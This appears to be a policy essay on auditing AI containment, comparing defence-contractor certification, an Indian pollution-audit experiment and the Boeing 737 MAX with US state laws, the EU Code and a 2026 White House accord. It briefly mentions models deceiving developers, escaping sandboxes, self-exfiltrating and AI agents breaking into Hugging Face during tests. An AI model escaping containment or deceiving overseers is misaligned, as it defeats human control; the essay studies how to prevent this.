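The certification scheme most like one for AI containment is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Defense Department created to check that its suppliers protect sensitive information. Foreign governments want this information, and the department can't easily see how well its suppliers guard it.

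### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting self-attestation

Many Department of Defense contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as some engineering drawings. Their contracts require them to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years the department mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied. According to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the scheme, it announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from this "self-attestation" model.

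In July 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out, for reasons such as expired contracts or having no controlled unclassified information on their own networks. At the remaining nine, the auditors found failures to use multifactor login and strong passwords, fix known vulnerabilities, and protect data on removable media. The offices that awarded the contracts had no process for checking a contractor's security beforehand and didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

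The auditors did not choose the contractors by statistical sampling, so nobody can infer what share of the 12,075 had similar problems. Some of the faults were also minor. One contractor, for example, locked idle accounts only after 60 minutes. The findings show that a signed contract was poor evidence of security, but not that an assessor hired by the contractor would have reported the faults.

A 2020 rule required contracting officers to verify that contractors had met the requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) noted that the rule covered only new contracts and those that the department extended. The government also had too few assessors of its own. By October 2024 they had examined 357 organisations, while the Department of Defense expected 8,350 medium and large ones to need an outside assessment.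 The department therefore planned to rely mainly on private firms.

### What the three levels require

| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who was meant to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpublished information from a federal contract | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | NIST's 110 | The contractor or an authorised private firm, every three years |
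| 3 | The same kind of information, where sophisticated attackers are a particular concern | The 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, after a private firm has certified Level 2 |

Self-assessment at Level 2 was meant to be the exception. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected 35% of its industrial base to need a private assessor at that level and only 2% to be able to assess itself.

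CMMC's levels mostly set how much protection a contractor needs, so despite the name they are not maturity levels of the kind SaferAI awards. The department separately records who assessed the contractor. A contractor's status is either "Level 2 (Self)" or "Level 2 (C3PAO)", where C3PAO is the official abbreviation for a private assessor. AI developers could usefully copy this label, because it prevents a company from presenting its own assessment as someone else's.

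A contractor that scores at least 80% can pass Level 2 conditionally if the rules allow it to postpone the requirements it missed. It then has 180 days to meet them and pass a second assessment. Government assessors can also check the result. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the government's findings take precedence over a self-assessment or a private assessor's report.

### The return to self-assessment in 2026

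The department planned to introduce the checks gradually. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, private certification at Level 2 was due a year later, Level 3 would follow in 2027, and the whole scheme would apply from 2028. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended everything after the first phase. It still requires self-assessments and carries out selected government assessments.

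MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a 3 September memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for private assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms by late October. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

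Cost was the main reason. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) cites a government estimate that compliance can cost a small business almost $600,000. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes needed to pass. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the scheme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time.

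None of this implies that private assessors were inaccurate. The department stopped the requirement before it took effect, so there is no record of whether certified contractors lose less information than those that assess themselves. CMMC is good evidence of why a large customer wanted outside checks and how expensive they can be for small suppliers, but it provides very little evidence of whether they work.

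The cost objection is also much weaker for AI developers. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, which could ruin a five-person machine shop but would be a minor expense for a company that spends far more than that training a single model.

Some customers may keep asking for certificates anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78.2% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, who deal with the department directly, were relaxing the requirement for their own suppliers. Redspin, the assessment firm behind the survey, has an interest in the results, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Even so, a bank or government agency that buys access to an AI model could insist on a certificate before any law required one.

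### What the Gujarat experiment found

Better evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state already required highly polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

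The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements at the factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

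Repeat measurements showed that the old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. If every reported violator really was over the limit, then so were 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report. A clean report therefore lowered the chance that a factory was breaking the rule only from 59% to about 56%.

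Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was compliant. Factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Whether outside auditors are more truthful depends heavily on their incentives. Both groups of factories had third-party auditors, so a reader who knew only that an independent firm had signed a report could not have told whether it was useful.

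### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus came a year later, which gives some indication of its separate effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the new system. The fixed fee may have mattered in itself, since some factories had been paying too little to cover a proper set of measurements.

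Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old, so the reform did not simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A simple model shows how each part could have helped. Let *g* be what an auditor gains by hiding a violation, *q* the chance that someone catches him, and *L* what he then loses. If he cares only about money, he lies when

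*g* > *qL*.

Under the old system *g* was large, because a factory could hire another auditor after a bad report. Random assignment and central payment reduced *g*, since the factory could no longer reward the auditor with next year's contract. The repeat measurements raised *q*, and the accuracy bonus raised *L*. Any one of these changes could in theory be enough to make honest reporting the auditor's better option, and a reformer who can't make all of them can try to compensate with the others.

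### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is the usual example of certification that works, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing employees, whom the FAA allowed to act on its behalf, had done much of the certification work. This practice was legal and long established, partly because the FAA has far fewer engineers than the companies it oversees.

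Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off. Boeing also made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not know about the change when they assessed the aircraft.

In September 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

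Independence was the condition most clearly missing, because the people checking Boeing's work depended on Boeing for their careers. The FAA's own reviews were supposed to compensate, but they relied on an out-of-date description and so couldn't catch a fault in the current design. Other conditions were present, including detailed safety standards. Boeing also had every reason to fear liability, but this didn't make up for the lack of independence. In January 2021, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

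AI developers could repeat both mistakes. A company's own safety staff may know about a dangerous test result and say nothing, and outside evaluators may assess a sandbox or model that the company has since changed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

CMMC would have left contractors to pay their own assessors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Accreditation and government re-checks make it better than that system, but the conflict of interest remains. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so that they depend less on the AI companies they audit.

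A central fund should be easy to adapt to AI, because only a dozen or so large developers would have to pay a fee and the sums are small by the industry's standards. The fund could belong to a government or to an independent body on which developers have no majority.

Random assignment would be harder for AI developers. Gujarat had enough auditors to make the assignment hard to predict, whereas few organisations can audit an advanced AI developer and some of them already work for one. If four firms are qualified and two have conflicts of interest, the developer knows it will get one of the other two. An outside body could still choose between them, which would remove most of the commercial pressure even if the choice were predictable. The developer might reasonably insist on security checks for the auditor's staff, but it shouldn't have a veto over the choice of firm.

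### Re-checks when there are few developers

Gujarat's auditors took many measurements, so repeating 20% of them was a serious deterrent. If an auditor faked ten, there was an 89% chance that someone would repeat at least one. If an AI auditor writes only two reports a year, the same rate gives a 36% chance that someone will re-check at least one.

The solution is to re-check all of them. Re-checking twelve developers at $1 million each would cost $12 million a year. Government assessors could do the work, as they do for CMMC, or a second private team could. Whoever does it should make a fresh search for copies of the model weights.

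Re-checks alone may still be too weak if the developer pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million in future fees from a developer and would lose them by giving it a bad report. Suppose also that a second team finds a concealed weakness in half the cases it re-checks. If the second team re-checks 20% of reports, *q* is 10%, and honesty is more profitable only if the auditor would lose more than $50 million when caught. If it re-checks every report, the figure falls to $10 million. That is more realistic but could still be more than a small non-profit has, which is a strong reason to change who pays as well.

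CMMC's three-year interval between full assessments would be much too long for AI. The invented developer's arrangement, which had a 28% chance of lasting a year unchanged, would have about a 2% chance of lasting three.

### Liability before anything is stolen

Making companies liable only for the damage after a theft is a poor way to protect model weights. The thief may never be discovered, and the damage could exceed anything the developer or its auditor can pay. An audit firm worth $10 million can lose at most $10 million, whether a theft causes $500 million of damage or $25 billion.

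American defence contractors face a more useful kind of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government pursue companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a case from November against the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that they took payments despite knowing that they did not meet their contracts' security requirements, and that they submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security, but it did not allege that anyone had broken in.

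This would suit containment well because it penalizes the false statement itself, even if no catastrophe has occurred. It also gives CMMC's self-assessments more weight than an AI company's voluntary report, even with private certification suspended. But the Act covers only claims on government money. It could apply to an AI developer if a government contract made secure containment a condition of payment, and Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement. Enforcing a developer's promise to the general public would still require another law.

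Auditors also need something to lose. A small firm would probably fear losing the right to audit more than a lawsuit for more money than it has. That threat only works if somebody grants the right and is willing to take it away.

### Whether the standard can catch a false report

Repeat measurements exposed misreporting by Gujarat's auditors because the auditors and the independent staff measured the same thing against a fixed limit. An auditor who had recorded a number just below the limit could hardly defend it if the chimney's true reading was far above.

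Even in ordinary computer security, requirements can be unclear. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity. The department's information office objected that government rules did not allow the department to demand this. The auditors and the department disagreed about what the standard could require, as well as whether contractors met it.

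AI containment has no settled standard, and the most important claims about it are forecasts, which nobody can check by repeating a measurement. An auditor who wants to please the company can therefore choose a low estimate and defend it as professional judgement.

Attackers make the problem worse for containment than for smoke filters, because a criminal group studies whatever defences it meets, and a model in a sandbox may do the same. A precise list such as CMMC's would let a second auditor catch a false report, but it would have the usual gaps. The 80% pass mark would be especially hard to justify, since a single missing control may be all a thief needs.

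A reasonable compromise is to certify the findings that another auditor could check. Auditors can establish how many copies of the weights exist, who can open each one, whether the limit on outbound traffic works, and whether a sandbox has a route to the internet. They should give their estimate of the remaining risk as a signed opinion and explain how they reached it. In the invented case, a second team could prove the first one wrong about the backup, but not about the 1% chance that criminals would get in through a supplier.

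Good incentives would therefore help less with AI than they did in Gujarat. Auditors there had mostly been hiding facts that they knew or could easily have measured, and the reform gave them a reason to report those facts. Honest AI auditors could still miss a way for a model to escape its sandbox that nobody has thought of yet. Paying them from a central fund would make them more willing to admit that they don't know.

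It will also be hard to show that AI audits prevent thefts. Suppose six developers had excellent audits and a 5% chance each of a theft per year, while six others had no audits and a 20% chance. The first group would expect 0.3 thefts a year and the second 1.2, so it could take years to tell the difference from luck, even if every theft came to light. Researchers would learn sooner by counting how often a second audit team contradicts the first, which is how Duflo and colleagues found that many of Gujarat's clean reports were false.

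## What laws and voluntary accords require

Several governments now have rules relevant to containment, but none requires a formal certificate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act accept a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes. The European Union's Code of Practice adds outside evaluation of the model, and Illinois will add an annual independent audit starting in 2028. Two other California laws regulate the auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using an outside auditor but is not legally binding.

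| Rule | What shows compliance | Who must comply | Start | Maximum penalty | What it covers of containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Security of unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, "in detail" | As in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |
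| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Documents for the regulator and outside evaluation of the model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Theft of weights and self-exfiltration |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and annual independent audit | As in California | January 2028 for both | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |
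| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment by a body the state has designated | Nobody | Criteria due by January 2028 | None for developers | Nothing specific |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of the auditor | Auditors who check compliance with state law | January 2029 | Removal from the registry | Nothing specific |
| White House accord | Assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies, voluntarily | September 2026 | None | Models breaking into other systems |

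### Self-reports in California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since adopted much of its wording.

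All three states require a large developer to describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. A model that customers can use only through the developer's servers still has unreleased weights, so the requirement applies to most leading commercial models. The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

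None of these laws sets a minimum level of security. A developer that published a framework for stopping lone hackers and followed it would probably comply, even if a criminal group could easily steal the weights. The state can fine a developer for failing to publish a proper framework or for breaking its published one, but not simply for having weak security.

New York's law requires a slightly more detailed document. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, whereas Illinois requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's law also creates an office within the state's financial services department that can write further rules. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act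 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for later, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under that clause. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill narrowed the reporting rules to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

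An escape that injures nobody may still have to be reported if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not apply to evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during hacking tests, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the company had to report the break-in.

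### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider can therefore break the law by having poor security, regardless of the commitments in its own framework.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including outside groups and insiders. The security chapter also covers models that might copy themselves out of the provider's systems. Signatories may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. This is similar to SaferAI's distinction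 between a containment threshold and the measures that meet it.

The Code also requires qualified outsiders to evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A provider can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may be necessary while there are so few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to search hard. The evaluation mainly covers what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Code provides separately for outside security reviews in some circumstances, so an outside evaluator's report does not show that anyone has tested the security of the weights by trying to steal them.

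Companies don't have to sign the Code. Meta declined in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

The Commission's power to fine these providers began in August 2026. A 3% fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Signatories give the Commission their framework and a report on each model, but need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission may therefore know much more than the public about how well a company protects its model weights.

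### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois requires an outside audit, while California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition of a large developer, whichever is later.

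The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

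Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that the processes work. That is true of processes, but whether an audit also addresses the level of risk depends on what the developer's framework promises. If the developer in the invented case wrote its 5% limit into its framework, the auditor would have to consider whether the company had kept to it. But if the framework promised only "appropriate" security, the auditor could report full compliance without saying anything about the chance of theft.

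The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies, which reduces the risk that the audit leaks secrets. The developer may also redact the report for security or commercial confidentiality, even in the copy that the state's Attorney General requests, so the officials who enforce the law might not see the evidence they need.

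The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois Act forbids making the payment depend on the result and bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic under the Act, even though Anthropic would be allowed to pay for the audit itself.

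The fines alone give developers little reason to hire a thorough auditor. A developer that skipped its first audit would be fined at most $1 million, no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit. Later violations carry fines of up to $3 million each, and the bad publicity might cost more.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws about who may check AI systems. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, auditors that the state designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or lets its own cybersecurity lapse.

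Designating an auditor resembles accreditation, because the state judges the auditor and expressly does not endorse any AI model. Developers don't have to use designated organisations. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards for AI systems, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law omits the commission and both sets of standards, so each organisation proposes its own methods when it applies for designation.

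AB 1405 is compulsory only for auditors. From 1 January 2029, they must register before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Under the independence rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

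The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not examine, and any important gaps in access. Readers need this information to judge a claim about containment. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not the public, so a company could announce a favourable result without mentioning the gaps. If the omission made the announcement materially misleading, SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply.

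A security firm that tries to steal a developer's model weights at the developer's request might not need to register, since it may be testing security without assessing compliance with any law. A firm that audits whether the developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 probably would need to, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. It would be odd for the state to regulate the audit more strictly than the attempted theft, which is a better test of whether thieves can get in.

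Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028 and California's registry in 2029. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and legislators may well pass more audit laws that year.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

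Unlike the state laws, the accord directly addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work as intended. The four commitments don't mention theft of model weights, although a broad reading of cybersecurity could include it.

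Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards. Until they agree, one signatory could hire METR for a year and another a consultant for a week, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

A signatory that ignores the accord faces no fine, and no regulator can order it to comply. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitment as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The government could still apply political pressure or give its contracts to a more compliant rival, but neither would happen automatically.

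State law could indirectly give the promise some force. A company that ignores the accord and says nothing has broken no law, but if it falsely claims that an external auditor has checked its controls, California can fine it for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it copies the commitment into its published framework, breaking that commitment violates SB 53. Whether signatories include the commitment in their frameworks would be a fairly good test of how seriously they take the accord. The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

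Signing the accord doesn't exempt a company from the Illinois audit. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if those federal rules require equivalent audits and have equivalent standards for reporting incidents. The accord sets no audit standard, and its four commitments include no duty to report incidents to a government.

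### Whether fines reward vague promises

If a state fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, developers can reduce their legal risk by writing vague ones. A developer that promises to halt at 60% on a hacking test unless it can prove its containment is sufficient takes on much more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate measures". On this view, SB 53 punishes the companies that made the most useful commitments and encourages others to use weaker wording, such as "may" instead of "will".

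Companies had begun weakening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. xAI did so in August 2025, while the law was still a bill. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. That timing is consistent with the law having caused the change, but Anthropic gave detailed reasons unrelated to fines. Neither case shows that the law made frameworks vaguer.

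The fines are also too small to explain much of the vagueness in companies' promises by themselves. If a developer sees a 20% chance of breaking a precise promise and expects the full $1 million fine if it does, the promise's expected cost is $200,000, or 0.04% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. The developer's lawyers may worry more about a public finding that it broke the law, or about plaintiffs using the broken promise as evidence in another case. The fines are also too small to make companies keep expensive promises.

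A vague framework can also violate the law. New York can fine a developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and a framework that says only "appropriate measures" hardly describes anything "in detail", as the law requires. Suppose the maximum fine is the same for a vague framework and a broken promise. If a developer has a 20% chance of breaking a precise promise, fines favour precision only if the state has more than a 20% chance of successfully challenging a vague framework. That would take a fairly active regulator. New York's new office could help by writing rules on how much detail is enough. Illinois has a weaker basis for challenging vague frameworks because its law requires developers to describe an "approach".

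Developers must also publish any material change to their framework within 30 days and justify it. This lets the public see when a developer weakens its framework, but doesn't prevent the developer from doing so.

The most reliable solution is a minimum duty that doesn't depend on what the company has promised. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version has no such duty. Although "appropriate" is vague in a statute too, a court decides what it means there, and a developer can't lower the standard by editing its website. The EU's requirement of adequate cybersecurity works the same way.

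### Whether a certificate becomes a shield

A developer might also use a certificate or published report to avoid compensating people for harm that better containment would have prevented.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026 and separate from SB 315, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Forgetting an old backup of the weights is careless but probably not reckless. If criminals found the backup and used the model to cause $2 billion of property damage, which is above the bill's $1 billion minimum, the developer's own published documents could shield it from liability and leave the victims without compensation.

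An earlier version of SB 813 gave similar credit to outside certification. LegiPlex's summary of that version, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers in civil cases involving certified models. This is better than rewarding a self-report, because someone else has at least checked. But it would also give companies a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

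In the invented case, the forgotten backup adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft, and a theft has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of damage, so the expected damage is $1 million a year. If finding and deleting the backup costs $300,000, a developer liable for the damage should do it. If a certificate gave the developer complete immunity, liability would give it no reason to do so. If the certificate only halved its chance of losing in court, its expected liability would be $500,000 a year, and deleting the backup would still be worthwhile.

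Supporters of legal credit can reply that a voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to take part. An audit is expensive and creates a written record of the company's weaknesses. If it brings no benefit in court, the companies with the worst security are the least likely to ask for one, and the public learns nothing about them.

California ultimately decided that an audit under SB 813's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This seems about right, since a court can consider what the auditors examined, how recently, and whether the developer told them the truth. But if the auditors had found the backup and the developer had left it in place, their report would be powerful evidence against the developer. A company that expects bad findings may therefore decide not to commission an audit.

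Illinois avoids that problem by making the audit compulsory, so it doesn't need to offer protection in return. Its Act also leaves duties under other laws intact. Victims can't sue under the Act itself, but a clean audit doesn't prevent them from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

Courts would still have to decide how much weight to give a clean audit. Clean reports meant almost nothing under Gujarat's old pollution-audit system, so a judge who treated one as strong evidence of care would have been misled. A developer that wants credit for an audit should have to show who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see and whether anyone had checked the auditor's earlier work.
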